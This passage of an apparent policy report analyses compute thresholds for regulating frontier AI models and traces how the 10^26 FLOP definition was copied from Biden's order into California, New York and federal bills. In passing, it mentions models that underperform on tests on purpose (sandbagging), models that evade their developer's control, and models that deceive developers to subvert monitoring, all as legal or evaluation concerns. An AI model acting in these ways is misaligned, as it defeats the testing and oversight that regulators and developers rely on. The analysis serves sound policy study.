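The order's drafters could have read the paper, and the order repeats one of its odder phrases, about evading human control. It is not known who chose the number or why. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that neither the order nor the EU AI Act justifies its figure. The shared number is weaker evidence of borrowing than the shared phrase. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 10^26 is roughly five times the compute that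 OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so an official who wanted a round figure above every existing model could have chosen it independently. A match on a less round number, such as 3 × 10^26, would have been stronger evidence.

The EU Act's threshold, 10^25, is a tenth of the American one. The difference reflects different aims as well as different degrees of caution. In mid-2024 Heim and his co-author Leonie Koessler placed the most advanced existing models between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold therefore covered models already on sale, which suits a definition based on matching the most advanced models. The American threshold was meant for the next generation of models.

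### From parameters to FLOP and dollars

Engineers usually estimate training compute with the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which brings the total to six.

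Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its full rated speed, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 530,000 chip-weeks at that speed, and more in practice, because chips don't run at full speed during training.

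In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching both thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed Nvidia's H100 chips, 40 per cent efficiency and a bulk rental price of $2 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. He then added 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million for the American threshold of 10^26 and $10.4 million for the European threshold of 10^25. With older A100 chips at 80 cents an hour, reaching the American threshold came to $119 million before any allowance for failures.

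In August 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated costs of $70 million and $7 million, close to Clark's figures before that allowance. Their estimate covers only the final training run, at a rental price they call rather optimistic. Developing a model can cost far more in total. Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, although it used only about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP.

The price of computation also falls. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years. If that rate has held, the computation that Clark priced at $104 million cost about $52 million by spring 2026. Cheaper chips let more companies afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, without making such a model any more dangerous.

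### Why a number is easy to copy

A developer has to reserve chips and money before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use. A legislature can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. If those duties depended on test results, they would begin too late.

Outsiders can also check a model's training compute. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and they can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing its data or the design of its model. Outside checks matter because companies have an interest in deciding that a law doesn't apply to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance."

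A compute threshold is also easy to copy. A legislature that adopts the phrase "highly capable" has to say how capable, and someone then has to design a test, but a legislature can take the figure of 10^26 operations directly from another government's text. Legislators who disagree about what the danger is can still agree on a threshold, as they can on the term "systemic risk".

A compute threshold also lets legislators promise to leave start-ups and universities alone. At 2024 prices, a training run above the American threshold cost tens of millions of dollars, so any developer that crossed it could presumably afford compliance staff.

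Two laws with identical thresholds may, however, cover different models, because *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The order referred to the computing power used to train a model and did not explain how to count it. A recital of the EU Act includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on broad data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 for synthetic data and fine-tuning. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold, but the model would fall below it if only pre-training counted.

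### How the threshold goes out of date

The best-known weakness of compute thresholds is that better model designs and training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. Estimates cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, for both image classifiers and language models, suggest that this algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, or about a 2.5-fold gain each year.

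Even small differences in the rate matter over three years. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP (10^26 ÷ 27) in 2026. The table compares this with the nine-month estimate and with a faster, assumed rate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute for the same capability after three years | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
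| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Fourfold (assumed) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model with the capability that the American order targeted in October 2023 could have been trained by about April 2026 with too little compute to reach the European threshold. The calculation is rough, because only a few researchers have measured algorithmic progress and the result depends on which performance test they use. It also tracks only capability, which is one part of danger. If models of that capability turn out to do little harm, it does not matter that later ones fall below the threshold.

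Even a newly set training-compute threshold can miss risk that depends on how a model is used. A user can have a model reason step by step, or ask it the same question a hundred times and keep the best answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such techniques can greatly change how risky a model is without adding any training compute. A developer can plan for this and build an equally capable system by using less compute for training and more for each answer.

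Distillation is another route, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation, and it may fall well below the threshold if a law counts only its own training. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues identified a related loophole, in which someone could publish a model just under the threshold and someone else could train it further until its total training compute exceeded the threshold. They suggested minimal rules for releasing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

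The formula fits reinforcement learning less well. In this training, a model attempts tasks, receives a score and adjusts itself towards whatever scored well. Producing the attempts takes computation that the N and D of the original run don't capture. Heim and Koessler thought it safe to leave out post-training because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Their argument depends on those shares staying small. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, counting only pre-training misses half the total.

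Even an exact count of training compute would be a poor measure of danger. Compute is only loosely related to a model's error rate, as is the error rate to its capabilities, and its capabilities to the harm it might do. GPT-3's early versions could barely add or subtract, but the skill appeared rather abruptly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. No theory had predicted that point, and none identifies 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as the point where a model becomes able to help with a pathogen. Specialised biological tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so they can fall far below a threshold designed for the latter.

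### Which models are above the lines

In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had been officially reported above 10^25, and outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above that level. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to the models above 10^25.

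Training compute is less certain for the models of 2026, because many developers don't publish it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate gives about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the leading models of 2026 are probably well above both thresholds. This is a rough extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model. A company that moved much of its spending from pre-training to later stages could be below the trend and still have one of the best models in the world.

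The number of models above the thresholds is likely to keep growing. Extrapolations from recent trends suggest that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of ordinary large models while missing smaller ones with the abilities that originally worried lawmakers.

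### A first filter, or the wrong measure

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She was one of 24 people listed as authors on the paper that offered 10^26 as an example. Her conclusion is less of a reversal than this suggests, because the list included people who had only given feedback or attended a workshop, and a first-page note said that authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper also warned that better data and algorithms could make up for less compute.

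Her main evidence is that small models keep outperforming larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These results are good evidence against judging a model by its size, but weaker evidence against a compute threshold. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 176 billion if its developer trains it on 22 times as many tokens. Some of the small models' advantage could therefore come from longer training, which would count toward a compute threshold. Hooker's stronger argument is that better data and training methods raise performance without raising the FLOP count.

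She also argues that models far below either threshold already do harm, such as by repeating private information from their training data. Government has few people with AI experience, and working on hypothetical future models leaves them less time for these existing ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, repeats the point. Hooker ran the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and so had a commercial interest in the question, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

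Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and think most AI rules, including those on discrimination in hiring, shouldn't depend on it. They defend a narrower use, in which a compute threshold picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and tests of each model's capabilities then determine what its developer has to do. They compare this to pollution control in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment. They say Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what existing laws use thresholds for.

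Defenders of compute thresholds are right that a false alarm does little damage when crossing the threshold only triggers tests. A developer whose model proves harmless has lost some time and the cost of the tests. But the tests can't catch a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because nobody has to test it. So the defence also depends on the claim that new dangers will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this claim explicitly, on the ground that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

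If that holds, regulators who watch the largest models get some warning before smaller ones gain the same abilities. They still have to act on it, and a law that covers only models above the threshold gives them no power over the smaller, cheaper models that match those abilities a year or two later. The threshold seems most defensible for reporting and testing, where the aim is to learn what the newest models can do. It is much weaker as a way to keep a given capability from people who would misuse it.

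Another complaint is that thresholds give developers unhelpful incentives. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* observes that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies already have strong reasons to use less compute, and that a legal threshold gives them one more. This effect is real but probably small, because a developer that can halve a $50 million run will do so regardless of the law. A bigger worry seems to be that developers near the threshold will deliberately avoid it, for instance by splitting a training run between suppliers or counting compute in a way that keeps the total below the limit.

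### Ways to repair a threshold

The obvious way to keep a compute threshold current is to let regulators change it. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly, and the EU Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of years. The history of American export controls on high-performance computers suggests that the power to update a threshold isn't enough if the updates come late. American agencies can move faster where Congress lets them issue a rule first and take comments afterwards.

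It is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, since a smaller training run can then produce the same danger. But a lower threshold covers universities and start-ups, in growing numbers as computing gets cheaper, and a regulator with a fixed staff then has less time for each. If tests show that models of a given size are fairly harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself, the threshold should rise. A regulator with the power to update it still has to decide which of these considerations matters most, and the original definition of the problem may not provide an answer.

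Some proposals would make the threshold adjust automatically. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that lowers it as models improve on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. Hooker prefers a percentile, so that the law always covers the top percentage of models released in a given year. She would also combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Another option is to cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. On current trends, that would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models, rather than a number that grows each year.

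These relative thresholds keep the regulator's workload manageable, but they are less predictable than a fixed number. A developer can't be sure before training whether its model will rank high enough to be regulated, because that depends on its competitors' undisclosed work. Relative thresholds would also always regulate some models, even in a year when none of them was dangerous.

Lawmakers could instead test capabilities directly. This is closer to what the July definition was about, and most defenders of compute thresholds want such tests as a second stage. But they work badly as a first stage. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that it lacks one, and a small change in how testers phrase a question can change the result. A company could choose easy tests, or train its model to do poorly on the ones that count. The model might also underperform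 on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The results also arrive only after the developer has paid to train the model.

"Effective compute" adjusts the raw compute count for algorithmic progress, so that a law could refer to 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency". Heim and Koessler think companies can use it internally but advise regulators against it for now, because there is no agreed measure of performance to adjust by. A regulator would also need details of methods that developers would rather keep secret.

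### Regulating the company instead

Under all of these repairs, the law still regulates models. It could instead regulate companies, for example those above a certain annual revenue or those that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development. A covered company's duties would extend to all its relevant work, including models it distils, improves through reinforcement learning, or uses only internally. The company would stay covered if it shifted spending from training models to running them, and nobody would have to count FLOP.

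*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is wary of this approach. It sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's measured properties, or its effect on the world. It judges generic developer tests "generally undesirable". Some of the most important AI companies have fairly few employees, and the report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build an influential model. A test based on company size could also cover a supermarket chain that is trying out a chatbot, because the chain has enormous revenue and thousands of employees.

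The objection is strongest against headcount and total revenue. A test based on spending on AI research would leave out the supermarket and include a small laboratory with a large budget. But accountants have some freedom in what they call research, and a company could move the work into a subsidiary. The test could also miss a newcomer that does one very large training run with borrowed money. A legislature could cover only large companies that do large training runs, which would spare more small firms but also exempt any developer that fails either test. Covering developers that meet either test would close more gaps but would include more companies that pose little danger.

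The California report generally advises legislators to choose the threshold that fits the purpose of the law. If they want to shelter start-ups, a revenue test does that directly. They need tests of particular abilities to address the misuse of those abilities, and the number of users is a better guide to widespread disruption. On this reasoning, compute has no natural purpose as a threshold, and the report accepts it at most as an easy first screen.

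A test based on company spending also changes the problem definition. It treats an organisation with the means to build large models as the source of danger, whereas a compute threshold treats the model itself as the source, whoever builds it. The natural remedies then include internal controls, whistleblower protection and published safety policies. The July 2023 paper recommended some of these too, but for a problem it defined by what a model could do.

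## How one definition was copied from California to Congress

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models. He needed to define which models it covered, and President Biden's executive order had supplied a definition about three months earlier. The order required reports on models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. The same seven words appear in SB 1047, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, and in the California law that followed. A Republican president later revoked the order, but eighteen months after that, in July 2026, a Republican congressman introduced a federal bill with the same words.

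### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered a model only if it met the compute threshold and its training cost more than $100 million. According to Inside Global Tech, it covered a fine-tuned version if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

An early version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, also listed three kinds of harm such a model might cause. Someone might use the model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Or the model might do that much damage by acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. The first two resemble items in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The third puts the fear of an AI system acting without control into terms a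 court could apply, because the court would have to decide only whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime, not what the machine intended.

The bill placed heavy duties on developers. The version that the state Assembly passed by 41 votes to 9 required them to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm (Fortune, 2024). It also banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (California Legislature's summary). Before training began, developers had to be able to shut the model down completely (Foley & Lardner), and from 2026 they needed yearly outside audits (Pillsbury).

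Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected largely to the definition. He thought selecting models by cost and computation could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He asked a group of academics to advise on an alternative, and they published their report in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favoured transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but questioned thresholds based on compute or company size.

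Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed most of this advice about duties but little of it about scope. It kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the $100 million training cost with a company-size test, which places the fuller duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto. The compute threshold, the part of SB 1047 he had criticised most directly, thus became law, while the reasonable-care duty, the shutdown duty and the audits did not.

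### What California enacted

SB 53's central term is "catastrophic risk". An earlier version also defined "dangerous capabilities", the phrase Anderljung and colleagues used in July 2023. Amendments listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee show that legislators folded that definition into the new definition of "catastrophic risk".

In the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things:

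- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item appeared earlier in the July 2023 paper and in Biden's order. The statute excludes information that is already public in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

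Under the single-incident rule, if a model contributed to 40 deaths in each of three separate accidents, none of the accidents would meet the casualty test. The definition also excludes biased hiring, since lost jobs are neither injuries nor damage to property.

Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers must publish a less detailed report when they release a model, and both groups must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't set a limit on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

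### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. An early State Senate text used the older bill's term, "critical harm", and its $100 million cost test. It set the harm threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. Developers had to consider in their testing whether a model could evade control, but the text didn't treat evasion as a separate route to critical harm.

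This draft also closed the distillation loophole by counting any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, whatever its own training had cost. It required large developers to get a yearly outside audit and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of New York's wording with California's and adopted the $500 million revenue test. The final law dropped the ban on risky releases and the yearly audit.

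Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with the same 10^26 and $500 million tests, which also covered chatbots that children might use. The bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

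### The federal versions

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. They also borrowed the 10^26 threshold, but their bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying a model. That scheme is much closer to the licensing the senators proposed in 2023 than to SB 53.

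A fuller copy appeared on 4 June 2026 in the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes this 269-page discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members of the House. The draft also covers subjects such as AI education, fraud and research security. On 23 July the group introduced a shorter bill on frontier models alone, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925.

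In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, relaying that report, says the draft mirrors language in California laws, including SB 53. Anthropic has not published the draft, so its row in the table is based on press and law-firm accounts.

| Text | Model definition | Compute number | Company-size test | Harm threshold | Core duties | Status |
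|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | AI model whose training cost over $100m | 10^26 | None | Mass casualties or $500m damage | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Foundation model | 10^26 | $500m yearly revenue for fuller duties | More than 50 people or $1bn | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | In force |
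| RAISE Act (New York), early draft | AI model whose compute cost over $100m, or one distilled from it | 10^26 | $100m total spending on training compute | At least 100 people or $1bn | Safety protocol, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Signed December 2025, then rewritten |
| Great American AI Act | Foundation model | 10^26 | Yearly revenue of $50m, and $500m for a large developer | More than 50 people or $1bn | Transparency, review by licensed verifiers | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
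| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Foundation model | 10^26 | Over three years, $50m revenue and $1bn AI spending; upper tier $5bn and $10bn | More than 50 people or $1bn | Framework, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | In House committees |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models | Not public | In its framework, $500m yearly AI revenue or $1bn yearly AI research | More than 50 people or $1bn | Testing, outside evaluation, halts by court order | Private draft, October 2026 |

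The company-size tests vary most. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, while Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, requires only one of the two. A laboratory that had spent $4 billion on AI research over three years and earned $30 million would meet Anthropic's spending threshold but would not be a large developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Both would still require it to report on its models and on incidents.

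### Two clauses compared

Under California's SB 53, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. The definition in the House bill, H.R. 9925, begins with the same sentence. Both then count computation used after the original training run for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other" changes, which California calls "material modifications" and the House bill calls "substantial modification".

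That small change caused a problem because the House bill separately defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. Releasing weights uses no training compute, so the definition makes little sense in a clause about counting operations. The mistake is probably harmless, but it suggests that the drafters adapted an existing text without checking every term against the rest of the bill.

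There are other traces of copying. Both texts require a foundation model to be adaptable to a wide range of "distinctive" tasks, where most writers would say "distinct". SB 53's definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" in subdivision (i). The House bill refers to the "technical specifications" in subsection (l), but it numbers its definitions and has no subsection (l). L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, and "frontier model" is the bill's twelfth definition. The drafters presumably worked from a version with lettered definitions, as in California's statute.

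California and the House bill both set the casualty threshold at "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". New York's early draft set it at "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people". An explosion that seriously injured 60 people would therefore meet only the first threshold. None of these definitions includes a reason for its number. The choice between 50 and 100 probably matters less than the billion-dollar threshold all three share, because a serious cyberattack is likely to reach that one first.

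The July bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, followed California's definition more closely than the June draft had. The draft left out the requirement of a single incident and two of California's three exclusions. After a month of comments, the sponsors restored all of these and added, nearly word for word, California's clause on models that deceive their developers to subvert monitoring.

The House bill widens the definition in places. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available", which could include fairly basic advice if nobody else has published it. In California, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The House bill drops that condition, so a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt.

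### Why legislators copied it

The definition was copied partly because the same people kept coming back. Wiener wrote both California bills, and two advocacy groups, Encode and Economic Security California Action, formally sponsored both, as California allows outside groups to do. A third sponsor of SB 1047 was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. In Congress, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six members who had released the June draft. Cairney and Zahariadis stress that successful policy entrepreneurs are persistent, as were the advocates who lost in 2024 and returned with a narrower bill.

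An enacted text is also more attractive to copy than a research paper because lawyers have reviewed it, companies have fought over it, and a governor has signed it. Anyone who proposes it in another legislature can point out that the largest developers already comply. It therefore meets Kingdon's test of feasibility unusually well, which may explain why New York gave up much of its own wording.

Companies that operate nationally have their own reason to welcome copying, since a developer that has already written a framework for California can reuse it if the next law has the same definition. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a "harmonized national approach". He worries that states could adopt different definitions of AI products, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.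 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Being able to reuse a framework explains why companies tolerate copies, but it isn't evidence that they wrote them, although Anthropic has now done so.

These explanations all suggest caution about treating the spread of the definition as a sign of its quality. One legislature settled on 50 people and a billion dollars, and others reused those figures. The agreement would be better evidence if several legislatures had studied AI risk separately and each arrived at the same numbers. Because the text was copied, any error in California's version is now in several places.

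### The preemption bargain

The last reason for copying is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A member of Congress who wants to override California's statute has to offer its supporters something in return, and the obvious offer is to apply the same provisions nationwide.

In exchange, the June draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, according to McGuireWoods. The freeze would have lasted three years, and the new federal transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators signed a letter against it. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but harmful on balance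 because of the freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than drop it.

H.R. 9925 narrowed the clause. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing statutes would survive, but Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. (In November Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand.)

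Under this plan, California's definition would become federal law, and most of SB 53 would stop applying because the three areas are roughly what it covers. The clause on incident reporting is broader than the federal duties because it applies to any AI model and any developer, including developers below the 10^26 threshold, from whom the bill itself requires no reports. A state that thought the threshold too high could not require smaller developers to report incidents to it.

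The bill would also make the threshold hard to correct at the federal level. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute and company-size figures at least every two years, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency, but could only raise them. Efficiency gains are the main argument for lowering a compute threshold, but lowering it would take another act of Congress.

### New duties under the old definition

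Outside audits were in SB 1047 and in the first New York draft, and they returned in Congress in 2026 in a more elaborate form. The history of the duties is therefore not as simple as lawmakers weakening the rules after the veto and later strengthening them.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an outside auditor check every year that they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months on whether the framework is good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard, which SB 53 lacks, is hard to apply because somebody has to compare, say, faster drug research with a small chance of a pandemic. The verifiers would be largely immune from lawsuits if a catastrophe happened.

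SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down. The FRONTIER Act would create a new power for the Secretary of Commerce to order them to do so in an emergency. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and then for renewable periods of 90 days after a written finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. An order would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. The emergency orders would therefore address distillation, which the New York draft had tried to cover from the start.

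In SB 53, the 50-person threshold determines which risks companies must plan for and disclose. With these powers, the FRONTIER Act also uses it to determine when the government may intervene. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's draft takes this further. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest, since the federal government had forced it to suspend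 its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents AI laboratories recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars of damage. To halt a model after a similar break-in, the government would have to persuade a judge that something far worse was imminent.

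## Which framings survived the 2025 change of United States policy

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report large training runs. The revocation provides a rough natural test of how far officials had accepted the order's definitions, because they were now free to keep or drop its vocabulary. If the vocabulary depended on the order, it should have faded from later federal documents. If officials had come to take it for granted, which is Knaggård's test of a successful problem definition, it should have reappeared even under a president with no loyalty to the people who wrote it.

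### From the revocation to the Action Plan

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes 78 actions of the previous administration. The AI order is 59th on the list, between an order on COVID-19 rules for federal workers and one on sanctions related to the West Bank. The reasons Trump gave for the revocations concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and the order makes no argument about AI.

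The list also left one definition of frontier AI in force. The White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) on data centres, which Biden had signed six days earlier, defined frontier AI training as developing a model whose performance or computing resources "approximately match or surpass the state of the art". Trump didn't revoke that order until 23 July 2025, according to Counsel Stack. Unlike the definition by Anderljung and colleagues, the order's definition doesn't require a threat to public safety, so Biden's White House had already used "frontier" without that condition.

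Trump stated his own policy on 23 January in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It directed officials to identify everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The new order kept the statutory definition of AI that Biden's order had used, but it does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or compute. At the time, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the safety researchers' definition of the problem no longer had influence in Washington.

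Vice President JD Vance took a similar position in his speech at the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, as quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his priorities: American leadership, light regulation, AI without ideological bias, and growth that helps workers. In a passage reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, he did use the word "frontier", counting "frontier algorithms" among American strengths alongside semiconductor design.

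The older vocabulary began to return in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But CAISI would stay within the standards institute NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

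"Demonstrable" makes that sentence narrower than the July 2023 definition, which covered models that "could" be dangerous. A demonstrable risk is one that somebody can already show, so the word tends to exclude dangers that rest on forecasts, especially loss of control.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he promised both to free innovators from security standards and to hold them to those standards. Both readings seem right, because much of the testing work continued while the official reason for it changed.

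The administration published its full strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), on 23 July 2025. The plan describes a race for global dominance and says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". But one section could have appeared in a document from 2023. It warns that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks" through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons (archived copy, AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for these risks. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singles out this section as promising.

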